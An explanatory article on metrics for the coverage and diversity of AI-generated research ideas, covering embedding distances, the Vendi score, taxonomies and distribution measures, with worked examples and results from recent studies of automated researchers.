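# Coverage and Diversity Metrics for AI-Generated Research Ideas and Agendas

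## What does it mean to measure how much of a research field AI explores?

Coverage and diversity metrics measure how widely a set of AI-generated research ideas ranges over a field. A research idea here is a short proposal that names a question and a way to answer it, and a research agenda groups many such ideas under one aim or approach. Language models now write research ideas in very large numbers. For *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) collected 219,655 of them across 155 areas of science. Nobody can read that many, so anyone who wants to know which parts of a field the ideas cover needs a way to measure it.

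### Automated researchers and their range

An automated researcher is an AI system that does some or all of a scientist's work, such as proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments, interpreting results and choosing what to try next. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI reports that it had such a system by September 2026, and it aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, though people there still set the research priorities.

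Other groups have let the agents choose the ideas as well. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem, a workspace each and a shared forum, and let them propose and test their own methods. The researchers point out that a lab could in principle run thousands of such agents in parallel and compress months of human research into hours.

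That promise depends on the copies doing different things. A hundred copies of one model start with the same training and hunches, whereas a hundred people hired by a lab would bring different ones. If the copies all pick the same experiment, the lab gets one result and ninety-nine repetitions, a few of which are useful as checks, and the questions that none of them picked remain as neglected as before.

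Wen and colleagues observed something similar when they had agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. Scores ranged from 0 (no better than the weak teacher) to 1 (as good as training on the correct answers). Each agent received its own vague starting direction in one condition and none in the other. The agents without directions converged on a few approaches, which Wen and colleagues call entropy collapse. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, adds that these agents made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the human baseline of 0.23. The agents with directions reached 0.97. This is one comparison on one problem, so the size of the benefit on other problems is unknown.

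A shared scoreboard can make the crowding worse. *Agora* (2026), which presents a shared memory for groups of research agents, explains that agents that build on the best-scoring earlier attempt tend to pick the same one, so they produce many variations on one idea and leave the alternatives unexplored.

However, crowding is not always harmful. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set teams of five agents to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of language models. The agents converged heavily. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), 98% of the proposed methods relied on one training technique, and for power seeking the figure was 95%. Scores still kept rising, and across the ten problems the breadth of the agents' ideas did not correlate with how much scores improved. But people had chosen the problems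 beforehand and supplied benchmarks for each, so the agents could settle on whatever worked. The finding has much less bearing on agents that choose their own problems, because no benchmark score would show that they had all neglected the same one.

### Novelty, diversity and coverage

Novelty, diversity and coverage are different properties, and much confusion in this area comes from treating them as one. Novelty is how far a single idea departs from existing work. Diversity is how much the ideas in a set differ from one another, regardless of what other people have already published. Coverage is how much of a stated reference set (a collection of papers, ideas or categories) the ideas reach. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes all three in a study of product ideas, and the same distinctions apply to research.

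An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose a health agency wants research on preventing falls among older people, and its reference set has six topics: medication, exercise, eyesight, footwear, home design and hospital wards. A model submits six proposals, which might take any of the following four forms.

| The six proposals | Novelty | Diversity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
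| Six versions of a vibrating carpet, which no one has tried, that warns unsteady walkers | High | Low | 1 of 6 topics |
| A repeat of one well-known trial in each topic | Low | High | 6 of 6 topics |
| The same familiar phone reminder, adapted to each topic in turn | Low | Low | 6 of 6 topics |
| Untried studies of icy pavements, the inner ear, fear of falling, pets, alcohol and ambulance records | High | High | 0 of 6 topics |

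Ordinary review misses the carpet because a referee who reads any one of those proposals finds something new and passes it. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, study whole sets of ideas because each idea from a source can look novel, feasible and coherent while the source keeps making the same few moves. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) also warns that high novelty does not imply diversity, since a model can write unusual ideas that are all in one domain.

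The six studies in the last row might be the best in the set, but they score zero because they don't match anything on the agency's list.

Coverage and diversity also behave differently as a set of proposals grows. Adding a proposal either increases coverage or leaves it unchanged, but it can easily lower diversity if it resembles the proposals already there. A model that keeps writing similar ideas may therefore cover more and more of a reference set while its diversity score stays the same.

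### Embeddings and taxonomies

To compute any of this for thousands of texts, a researcher needs a rule for deciding how alike two proposals are. One common rule uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Terwiesch and colleagues used lists of 512 numbers, which serve as coordinates that give each idea a position in what they call the idea space. They illustrate this with three product ideas for students: an adjustable book holder, an adjustable laptop riser and a strap that fixes a water bottle to a backpack. The holder and the riser are close together in this space because both are adjustable stands that make reading more comfortable, while the strap is far from both.

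Cosine similarity measures that closeness by treating each idea as an arrow from the centre of the space. It depends on the angle between two arrows, not their lengths. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Negative values are possible but rare in practice. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity.

The same distances can measure novelty, diversity and coverage. *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (2026) distinguishes novelty, which compares generated ideas with the existing literature, from diversity, which compares them with each other. For coverage, Terwiesch and colleagues take each idea in the reference set and find the distance to the nearest AI idea.

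Embeddings can measure how spread out a set of ideas is without anyone deciding in advance what the field contains. However, the resulting number doesn't show which questions are missing, and it can only be interpreted by comparison. For example, an average distance of 0.55 is wide or narrow only relative to another average from the same embedding model.

A taxonomy is a list of categories with a rule for sorting ideas into them, so an empty category identifies a specific gap in coverage. The categories can be topics, agendas or kinds of research move. Chen, Zhao and Cohan sorted by move because they wanted categories that would fit both machine learning and the natural sciences. One axis records why a study is worth doing (such as a contradiction in the evidence or a missing explanation), and the other records how it makes its contribution (such as a formal derivation or a new artifact).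 They drafted 11 categories for the reasons and 9 for the methods from the guidance that American research funders give to applicants. They then tried the draft on 150 papers, with an "other" option for whatever did not fit. They merged categories that were nearly the same, split those that mixed motive with method, and ended with seven on each axis. An LLM labeller, a language model that assigns ideas to categories, did the sorting at scale.

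A taxonomy counts two proposals with the same label as the same, however little they share. The result also depends on where a person decided to draw the category boundaries. In the falls example, the six phone reminders each get their own category when sorted by topic, but all share one when sorted by method.

### Coverage of what?

The research space is the set of all ideas that someone could pursue in a field, most of which nobody has written down. Terwiesch and colleagues cite earlier estimates that even the idea spaces for new products, which are much narrower than science, hold thousands of distinct ideas. Nobody can list the whole research space, so nobody can calculate what share of it AI has reached. Every published coverage figure is instead a share of some substitute for that space.

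Published papers can stand in for the field. Chen, Zhao and Cohan compare the models' distribution over their categories with that of 11,683 papers from machine learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. Terwiesch and colleagues use 200 ideas that business students wrote in 2021, before language models were in wide use. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) uses human responses as the reference for open-ended writing, then looks for what the human texts that models miss have in common. A list of agendas drawn up by specialists could also serve as a reference.

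For each scientific field, Tang and Yang extracted keywords from the following year's papers and defined the most frequent 10% as the "frontier". The AI ideas covered 28.5% of those keywords. Human papers that followed up the same starting literature covered only 36.5%, so that is a better benchmark for the AI figure than 100%. The list leaves out subjects that few people worked on, so 28.5% is not a share of all science, or even of that year's science.

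### The choices behind a score

Measuring how much of a field AI explores requires first deciding what counts as one idea. Tang and Yang split each AI idea into a research question and its methods, and compared both with the five seed papers the model had started from. Only 10.5% of the ideas contained a question absent from the seed papers, while 90.4% contained a new method. An evaluator could therefore call the same collection derivative based on its questions or inventive based on its methods.

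The unit can be even smaller, such as a single code edit. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) studies agents that do research by changing code. It treats each edit as an idea, and separates how different the edits look as text from what kind of change they make. An agent can rewrite very different lines of code while increasingly trying the same kind of change. In *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found that leading models scored about the same on whether their exact idea had appeared before, but differed substantially on whether anyone had yet explored the variable, or combination of variables, that the idea changed.

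A model's diversity score depends at least as much on the prompt as on the model. Terwiesch and colleagues asked GPT-4o for product ideas in several ways and measured the diversity of each set of 100 by the average cosine distance between ideas. A plain request scored 0.679. Adding random personas to the prompt, such as a nursing student on night shifts, raised the score to 0.757, close to the 0.773 for ideas from human students. When GPT-4o generated each idea in a fresh session, without the others in context, the score fell to 0.452.

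Prompts for research ideas usually include papers to read, and these can make the resulting ideas more or less diverse. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), which uses 45,000 ideas from ten open-weight models, therefore reports diversity among ideas that share one set of source papers separately from diversity across all the sets. High diversity overall but low diversity within each set would suggest that the variety came from the source papers.

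Coverage also depends on the number of ideas. When Terwiesch and colleagues enlarged their AI pool from 100 ideas to 1,000, using the same model and prompt, the average distance from a human idea to its nearest AI neighbour fell from 0.546 to 0.478. Equal-sized samples are the fair way to compare a model with people. Measuring the full set is also sensible, because a lab that can generate a thousand ideas for almost nothing will do so, and may care more about how much they cover together.

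The size of the diversity gap between two sets of ideas can depend on the scoring rule. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 990 human ideas with 990 from GPT-4o under its default prompt. The humans score 98.8% on a count of unique concepts, and the model scores 47.8%. The humans also score as more diverse on a measure of collective similarity, where the standardized gap is 2.4 to 3.3 times as large as on measures based on categories.

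Finally, the result depends on the comparison group. If a model can write about any topic and the human papers come from a particular conference, a difference between them may only reflect topic. Chen, Zhao and Cohan address this by identifying four to eight earlier studies that each human paper probably grew out of, and giving the models the titles and abstracts of those studies. The human and AI ideas then share a starting point, but the human ideas include only those carried through to publication, not those the researchers dropped along the way.

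## How is diversity computed from text embeddings?

To compute the diversity of a set of research ideas, a researcher puts every idea into the same format, turns each one into an embedding, and summarises the distances between the embeddings in one number. There are many formulas for this number, and two of them can rank the same sets in opposite orders.

### From proposals to distances

Ideas being compared should share a format, because an embedding reflects a text's layout as well as its content. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, every idea has a title, a motivation, a core idea, an approach and a validation plan, and all the ideas are embedded with the same OpenAI model. *MindFlow* (2026), which presents a system for generating research ideas, embeds the motivation and the method separately, computes a diversity score for each, and averages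 the two. A set of ideas that address the same problem with many different methods therefore gets a middling score.

Researchers usually rescale every embedding to length 1. The cosine similarity of two ideas is then the dot product of their embeddings: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the products. Writing xᵢ for the embedding of idea i, the cosine distance between ideas i and j is

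d(i, j) = 1 − xᵢ · xⱼ

A set of n ideas has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 ideas produce 4,950 distances.

### A worked example

Two invented sets of four ideas show how different formulas use these distances. The paired set contains two copies of one idea and two copies of another, unrelated idea, so two of its six distances are 0 and the other four are 1. The even set contains four different ideas that overlap somewhat, and every distance is 0.667.

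| Score | Formula | Paired set | Even set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | sum of d(i, j) over all pairs ÷ number of pairs | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Mean distance to the centroid c | sum of [1 − cos(xᵢ, c)] ÷ n | 0.293 | 0.293 |
| Mean nearest-neighbour distance | sum of each idea's smallest d(i, j) ÷ n | 0 | 0.667 |
| Share of non-duplicates | number of distinct groups ÷ n | 50% | 100% |
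| Vendi score | exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ) | 2 | 3.46 |

The mean pairwise distance is the most common of these scores, and it gives the two sets the same value. The reason lies in the centroid, which is the average of all the embeddings. If L is the length of the centroid, then

mean pairwise distance = (1 − L²) × n/(n − 1)

When the ideas' embeddings point in similar directions, L is close to 1 and the score is close to 0. But two sets of the same size with equally long centroids always get the same score, however their ideas are arranged. The formula is practical because it doesn't require comparing every pair. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, used it to score six million Reddit comments.

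The mean cosine distance to the centroid equals 1 − L, so it ranks sets of equal size in the same order as the mean pairwise distance. Tang and Yang used a centroid-based score to check their finding that AI ideas are more concentrated than human papers. If each group had its own centroid, the score was almost certain to agree with that finding, so it adds little evidence. *Directed Diversity* (Cox, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which tried to get more varied ideas from crowd workers, used the 90th percentile of the distances to the centroid instead of the mean, which makes the value less dependent on a few extreme ideas.

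Comparing the centroids of two sets is even riskier, because averaging cancels out most of what is distinctive in each. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) compares pairs of reading lists on the same subfield that shared only about 3% of their papers. Their centroids still had an average cosine similarity of 0.868. Randomly splitting one topic's papers into two halves gave 0.884, so the score barely distinguished nearly disjoint lists from random halves of the same list.

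The mean nearest-neighbour distance measures redundancy. It is 0 for the paired set because every idea has a copy. It is also 0 for four copies of a single idea, so it doesn't show how many different ideas remain. It tends to fall as a set grows, since every new idea is another possible neighbour. An isolated idea raises it only through its own distance. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) also uses the average link length in a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects all the ideas. This average is 0.333 for the paired set (two links of 0 and one of 1) and 0 for four copies.

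Counting non-duplicates requires a threshold. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* links any two ideas with a cosine similarity above 0.80 and treats each connected group as one concept. If one idea resembles a second and the second resembles a third, this rule treats all three as one concept, even if the first and third have little in common. *FlowPIE* (2026), which describes another idea generator, uses a threshold of 0.65 in a duplicate count adapted from Si and colleagues. An idea whose similarity to the rest falls just below the threshold counts as much as one from another field. The share of non-duplicates usually falls as the set of ideas grows.

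### The Vendi score

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) adapts a common measure of diversity from ecology, the effective number of species, to items that aren't already sorted into species. A forest with ten equally common species has an effective number of ten, but if one species makes up nearly all the trees, the effective number is close to one.

The calculation starts with a table K of the similarities between all pairs, with 1s on the diagonal because every idea is identical to itself. Dividing every entry by n and computing the eigenvalues of the result gives n numbers, λ₁ to λₙ, that are never negative and add up to 1. Each eigenvalue is the share of the set that lies along one of n independent directions. The Vendi score is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of those shares:

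Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

A share of 0 contributes nothing to the sum.

For the paired set, the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The entropy is ln 2, or 0.693, and the score, its exponential, is 2, matching the two different ideas in the set. For the even set, the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.167, 0.167 and 0.167. The 0.5 reflects what all four ideas have in common, and the other three reflect how they differ. The entropy is 1.242 and the score is 3.46, a little under four because the ideas overlap.

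The score ranges from 1, when all the ideas are identical, to n, when they are all unrelated. It also depends on how evenly the ideas are spread. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* describes five hypotheses: one in physics, one in computational biology and three variations of the same idea about language processing. If the three variations count as identical and the other hypotheses as unrelated, the eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the score is 2.59. It would be 3 if the three distinct ideas were equally common.

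Mean pairwise distance also has a ceiling that the Vendi score avoids. In a large set split into equal groups, with ideas identical within a group and unrelated across groups, the mean distance is about 0.5 for two groups, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight, while the Vendi score doubles each time. Real text behaves similarly. In a software test, *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) scored 1,000 lines of news and scientific abstracts, then 1,000 lines from a mixture that also included GitHub and YouTube text. The mean distance rose 4%, from 0.917 to 0.952, while the Vendi score rose 47%, from 138 to 203.

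Clusters can even reverse a model's ranking. When Friedman and Dieng compared AI models that design molecules, one model ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but last by Vendi score. Its molecules differed a lot on average, but many were exact or near copies of each other.

Of the Vendi score's weaknesses, its dependence on set size is the most likely to mislead. If every pair of ideas has a distance of 0.667, as in the even set, the mean distance is 0.667 for any number of ideas, but the Vendi score rises from 3.46 for four ideas to 7.3 for ten and 39.4 for a hundred. Equal-sized samples therefore matter more for the Vendi score than for the mean distance. Terwiesch and colleagues used them even for distance scores, generating 2,000 ideas with each model and drawing 100 at random.

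Duplicating every idea in the paired set leaves the Vendi score at 2 but lowers the mean distance from 0.667 to 0.571. *Scanvas* (2026), which describes a tool for exploring design ideas, states that the mean distance is "not directly determined by the number of ideas". This is true when the added ideas are fresh samples from the same source, but not when they are copies.

None of these averages responds much to a single outlier in a large set. If 99 of 100 proposals are identical and the other is unrelated, the mean distance is 0.02 and the Vendi score is 1.06, even though the unrelated proposal may be the only one worth funding. Conversely, nonsense can score very well because random text is unlike everything else. Friedman and Dieng therefore recommend using the score alongside a measure of quality.

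*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) defines a family of Vendi scores that differ in their "order", which sets how much weight rare items get. Order 1 is the standard version. Order 0 counts the eigenvalues above zero, which gives 2 for the paired set and 4 for the even one. At infinite order, only the largest eigenvalue matters, and both sets score 2. A researcher who reports a Vendi score should therefore state its order.

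Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 scores on collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They varied one property at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, or how far apart the topics were. They then measured how closely each score's ordering of the collections matched the correct one, with a correlation of 1 meaning a perfect match. Averaged over the three tests, the correlation was 0.77 for the Vendi score, 0.82 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.88 for Graph Entropy, which is based on how evenly each text's distances to the others are spread. Mean pairwise distance did worse than all three, and the researchers advise against using it. The tests used single sentences, so the ranking might change for longer texts such as research proposals.

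### Distance to a reference set

The coverage measure that Terwiesch and colleagues used can be written in the same terms. For m reference items, the formula is

coverage distance = (1/m) × sum over reference items of the distance to the nearest AI idea

A lower value means better coverage. Suppose the reference set has three items. Two match the two ideas in the paired set, and the third is unrelated to both. The distances are 0, 0 and 1, so the coverage distance is 0.333. Adding more copies of the two ideas would not change this value, but adding an idea close to the third item would lower it.

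Clusters and outliers in the reference set affect the average distance. If people wrote 30 versions of one idea, an AI model gets credit 30 times for coming close to it, and a reference item that no AI idea resembles raises the average. An average of 0.5 could mean that every reference item is a moderate distance from an AI idea, or that half have an exact match and half have nothing nearby. Only the second case points to a clear gap, so it helps to list the reference items with the largest distances.

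### How much the embedding model matters

All of these formulas use similarities between embeddings, which vary widely depending on the embedding model. Liu and Shu embedded the same Reddit comments with three models and measured the average cosine similarity of random pairs. It was 0.924 with DeBERTa, 0.520 with BGE and 0.111 with mpnet. With a duplicate threshold of 0.80, a typical random pair would count as duplicates under DeBERTa but not under mpnet. DeBERTa was not trained to compare sentences, and its embeddings lie in a narrow cone. BGE and mpnet were built for comparison, but their averages still differ by 0.41.

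Diversity rankings are more stable than raw scores when the embedding model changes. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) tests whether rewording a prompt makes the answers more diverse, using three diversity scores on 12 topics at three scales. With an OpenAI embedding model, each of the five rewordings beat the original prompt in 79.6% to 91.7% of the comparisons. With a Google model, the range was 81.5% to 96.3%.

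Changing the embedding model can change the size of an effect even when its direction stays the same. Liu and Shu rescored 293 short stories from an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which some writers saw an AI-generated idea first. Those writers' stories were more alike under all three embedding models, but the gap ranged from 0.58 to 1.03 standard deviations. A score's weaknesses can also depend on the model. When Su and colleagues switched embedding models on the Wikipedia sentences, mean pairwise distance went from weak to strong at detecting how evenly the sentences were spread over topics.

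### Text length

In one test, Liu and Shu cut 20,000 comments of at least 150 words to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. The writers and topics stayed the same, so any change in similarity had to come from how much text was kept. Between 10 and 150 words, the average similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE, but stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with mpnet.

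The BGE change equals a drop of 0.160 in mean distance, more than three times the 0.045 gap that Tang and Yang found between human papers and AI ideas (0.599 against 0.554). Length may not explain their gap, since they used different texts and few proposals are only ten words long. But a study that compares short AI summaries with full human abstracts would need to rule out length as a cause.

Longer texts have more similar embeddings. Many embedding models produce a vector for each piece of a text and then average them, a step called pooling. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) attributes much of this similarity to pooling over content that changes within a text, rather than to length itself. If this is right, a proposal that moves from motivation to method to validation is especially prone to the problem, because averaging blurs those parts together.

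There is some evidence against a length effect. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) examines 4,410 texts and finds no single embedding dimension that correlates strongly enough with length to shift cosine similarity much. However, it checks dimensions and principal components one at a time, so it could miss a small effect spread across many of them. The truncation test is more convincing because it measures the similarities directly.

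Liu and Shu also reviewed 31 studies that use embeddings to measure how alike texts are. They rated none of the studies at risk from this problem among those that compared groups at one point in time and used either models built for comparing sentences or commercial embedding services. Most comparisons of AI and human research ideas fit that description. The risk is greater for studies that track diversity over several years, because typical text length can drift.

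Researchers can quickly check how much text length affects a diversity score by replacing every text with a random one of the same length from the pooled data and recomputing the score. In Liu and Shu's main case, an apparent change in how alike political comments were, these random replacements reproduced 81% of the effect. Researchers can also compare only texts of similar length. A popular alternative is to subtract the average embedding from each text's embedding and rescale the resulting vectors to length 1, but this reversed the finding on the short stories under all three embedding models, making the AI-assisted ones appear more diverse.

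### Style and shared templates

Measured diversity depends on what the embedding model represents, because two proposals can describe the same experiment in different words, or different experiments in the same style. Su and colleagues used the *emb-diversity* software to compare about 800 human essays and 800 AI essays on the same topics. With a model trained to capture meaning, the mean distances were almost identical, at 0.825 for the human essays and 0.824 for the AI essays. With a model trained to capture style, they were 0.348 for the human essays and 0.089 for the AI ones. A researcher could therefore use the same essays to claim either that AI writing is as diverse as human writing or that it is far more uniform.

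Embeddings meant to capture meaning may still pick up some writing style. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) tested this by having a language model reduce 6,000 American grant abstracts to key points and write them out again. Reassuringly, the average distance from each abstract to the previous year's grants hardly changed. But those earlier grants were in their original wording, so the test does not show whether the rewritten abstracts moved closer to each other, which is what a diversity score would measure.

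In *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), papers with the least AI-written text had an average distance of 0.781 to their nearest neighbour among papers from 2023, compared with 0.748 for those with the most. The smaller distance could come from similar phrasing or from similar research, which are hard to separate in practice.

A shared template more predictably lowers measured diversity. If every proposal has the same headings and stock phrases, every embedding contains a common component, which raises all the similarities. In a simple model where this component makes up 30% of each embedding's squared length, every distance shrinks by 30%. The mean distance of the even set would fall from 0.667 to 0.467, and its Vendi score from 3.46 to 2.81, though the ideas had not changed. Removing the headings before embedding helps. Putting the human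 ideas into the same template makes the comparison fairer, but if a language model does the rewriting, it may also erase real differences.

### Why raw values do not transfer between papers

Studies of research ideas differ on nearly all of these choices. *Structure Liberates* (2026), for example, embeds complete research plans and compares only five at a time.

| Study | Text embedded | Embedding model | Ideas compared | Score |
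|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* | Title and four short parts | text-embedding-3-large | 5 from one set of papers, or 50 pooled | Mean pairwise distance |
| *Structure Liberates* | Full research plan | jina-embeddings-v3 | 5 from one set of citations | Mean pairwise distance |
| *MindFlow* | Motivation and method separately | A Sentence-BERT model | All ideas in the set | Average of two mean pairwise distances |
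| *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* | Whole idea | Universal Sentence Encoder | 990 per condition | Share of unique concepts at 0.80 |

Even values of the same score can't always be compared across studies. GPT-4o's product ideas scored 0.679 and the AI research ideas in Tang and Yang's study scored 0.554, but the two studies embedded different kinds of text, and Tang and Yang measured distances within narrow research areas, where human papers are also fairly close together. The difference therefore doesn't show that AI is more inventive about products than about science.

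A diversity score becomes meaningful when the same study applies the same procedure to familiar texts. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports a Vendi score of 2.9 for hypotheses that a single model wrote about the same materials science paper. Hypotheses about different papers scored 6.5, which shows roughly how high the score goes when the subject changes. For biology papers, the two scores were 2.6 and 7.4. Random pairs, deliberate paraphrases and human ideas in the same format can also serve as comparisons.

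## How are ideas sorted into a taxonomy, and what has the sorting shown?

Researchers sort research ideas into a taxonomy by choosing a set of categories, labelling each idea, and checking some of the labels against human judgement. They then compare how different groups of ideas spread over the categories. The main finding so far is that language models rely on a few kinds of idea much more than people do, especially ideas that join separate lines of work.

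### Where the categories come from

Chen, Zhao and Cohan based their categories on guidance from American funders. For example, DARPA, the US military's research agency, asks applicants what limits current practice and what is new in their approach. These two questions match the taxonomy's two axes, which are the reason for a study (its "opportunity pattern") and its method. The draft taxonomy had an "other" option but the final version does not, so every idea has to fit one of the seven categories on each axis.

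Categories can also come from examples. *Beneath the Diff* clustered 187 descriptions of code edits from other systems' public logs and merged overlapping clusters. This produced nine categories that cover 96.4% of those edits, plus an "other" category for the rest. The list was fixed before the study ran its own agents, so the categories could not be adjusted to fit the results.

Language models created some taxonomies. In *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026), which presents tools for developing research ideas, Claude Opus 4.7 grouped 31 clusters of papers into 15 patterns, such as substituting one representation for another. In work on alignment failures, Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 draw on a literature review to make a separate list of method families for each failure.

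### Labelling the ideas and checking the labels

Chen, Zhao and Cohan's LLM labeller reads the motivation and method of each idea, along with the titles of the earlier papers behind it. The labeller picks a primary label on each axis and can add a secondary one. The instructions reserve the "synthesis" label for ideas that centre on joining separate lines of work. Without that rule, almost any method with several components could count as synthesis.

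Counting each idea only under its primary label makes the percentages add up to 100, but it hides ideas that fit two categories. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), a study of systems that generate research ideas, allows several labels per idea. Three people labelled 120 ideas as a method, a study or a resource, without knowing which system wrote them. Even with these broad categories, any two of them chose exactly the same labels for only 76% to 85% of the ideas.

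Two of the researchers on the Chen, Zhao and Cohan study reviewed 150 of their labeller's annotations, and agreement ranged from 0.81 to 0.93. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same 150 papers had been used to refine the taxonomy and the reviewers saw the model's label before deciding whether it was acceptable. Accepting a reasonable label is easier than independently choosing the same one from a list of seven.

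*Beneath the Diff* checked its categories on 200 edits that had not been used to design them. A keyword-based program and a language model labelled these edits separately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three people then labelled 300 edits, and their majority choice agreed with the program at a kappa of 0.81. Code edits are probably easier to classify than the reasons for a study, though.

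*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether an AI proposal and a human paper share a problem, motivation, approach or research plan. Three annotators answered the same questions for 40 pairs of documents without seeing the model's answers. The researchers chose pairs on which the model had given a mixture of answers. The model finds the same overall idea in fewer than one in a thousand proposal-paper pairs, so a random sample would have consisted almost entirely of obvious mismatches.

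### Four measures

To see what each of the usual measures adds, suppose a researcher takes 100 human studies on preventing falls among older people and 100 proposals from each of three models, and sorts them all into four topics.

| Source | Exercise / medication / home design / eyesight | Categories reached | Normalized entropy | Total variation distance from people | Jensen-Shannon divergence from people |
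|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 / 30 / 20 / 10 | 4 of 4 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 10 / 20 / 30 / 40 | 4 of 4 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.154 |
| Model B | 50 / 20 / 20 / 10 | 4 of 4 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.011 |
| Model C | 40 / 30 / 30 / 0 | 3 of 4 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.057 |

In the formulas, k is the number of categories, p is the share of a model's ideas in a given category, and q is the share of human ideas in the same category. Each sum runs over all categories.

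share of categories reached = number of categories with at least one idea ÷ k

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of categories that contain at least one idea. Model C has no proposals on eyesight, one of the four topics, so it scores 75%. But a model with 97 proposals on exercise and one on each of the other three topics would score 100%.

normalized entropy = −Σ p ln p ÷ ln k

Normalized entropy measures how evenly the ideas are spread across categories. It is 1 when every category has the same number of ideas and 0 when one category has them all. It doesn't require a human comparison group, but it doesn't show which categories are large. Model A has the same entropy as the people even though the people's largest categories are its smallest.

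total variation distance = ½ Σ |p − q|

Total variation distance detects that reversal. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' category shares. Forty of Model A's 100 proposals would have to change topic for its distribution to match the human one, so the distance is 0.40. *Trace2Eval* (2026), which compares test problems for coding agents with real users' requests, explains that without the halving, the same ideas would count twice, as an excess in one category and a shortfall in another.

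Jensen-Shannon divergence = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two and gives extra weight to categories that one source uses and the other almost never does. Models B and C have the same total variation distance, but C's divergence is five times as large because C omits eyesight. The divergence is harder to interpret than a share of ideas. Its maximum is 1 with base-2 logarithms and 0.693 with natural logarithms, so a study should state which base it uses.

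### Bridging and synthesis in 11,683 papers

Chen, Zhao and Cohan applied these measures to 5,994 papers from three machine learning conferences and 5,689 from *Nature Communications*. A language model listed the earlier studies behind each paper, leaving out any that its researchers could probably have done without. The lists averaged about six studies, and nine models each wrote one idea from every list. Every human and AI idea consisted of a motivation and a method.

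Bridging, which means connecting separate literatures, methods or bodies of evidence, motivated 12.1% of the human ideas and 47.1% to 64.2% of the AI-generated ones, depending on the model. Synthesis was the main method in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the AI-generated ones.

| Category | What it covers | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reason for the study** | | | |
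| Puzzle or contradiction | Conflicting evidence, a paradox or a surprising failure | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| Explanation gap | No account of why something happens | 31.8% | 26.2% |
| Scope mismatch | Narrow or unrealistic assumptions | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Evidence gap | No good way to measure, test or compare | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| Bridge opportunity | Separate lines of work that could be connected | 49.7% | 52.2% |
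| Failure or risk | Unreliability, bias or safety problems | 8.4% | 9.5% |
| Resource bottleneck | Limits on cost, data or time | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| **Method** | | | |
| Synthesis or unification | Combines or reconciles separate work | 38.7% | 22.5% |
| Extending scope | Makes earlier work apply more widely | 2.9% | 6.7% |
| Robustification | Reduces failures, bias or uncertainty | 3.5% | 8.3% |
| Formal derivation | Supplies a theory, proof or definition | 1.4% | 1.9% |
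| Empirical mapping | Measures, benchmarks or compares | 22.0% | 22.8% |
| Artifact or system | Builds a tool, device or material | 29.1% | 33.1% |
| Optimization or search | Searches for a better or cheaper solution | 2.3% | 4.6% |

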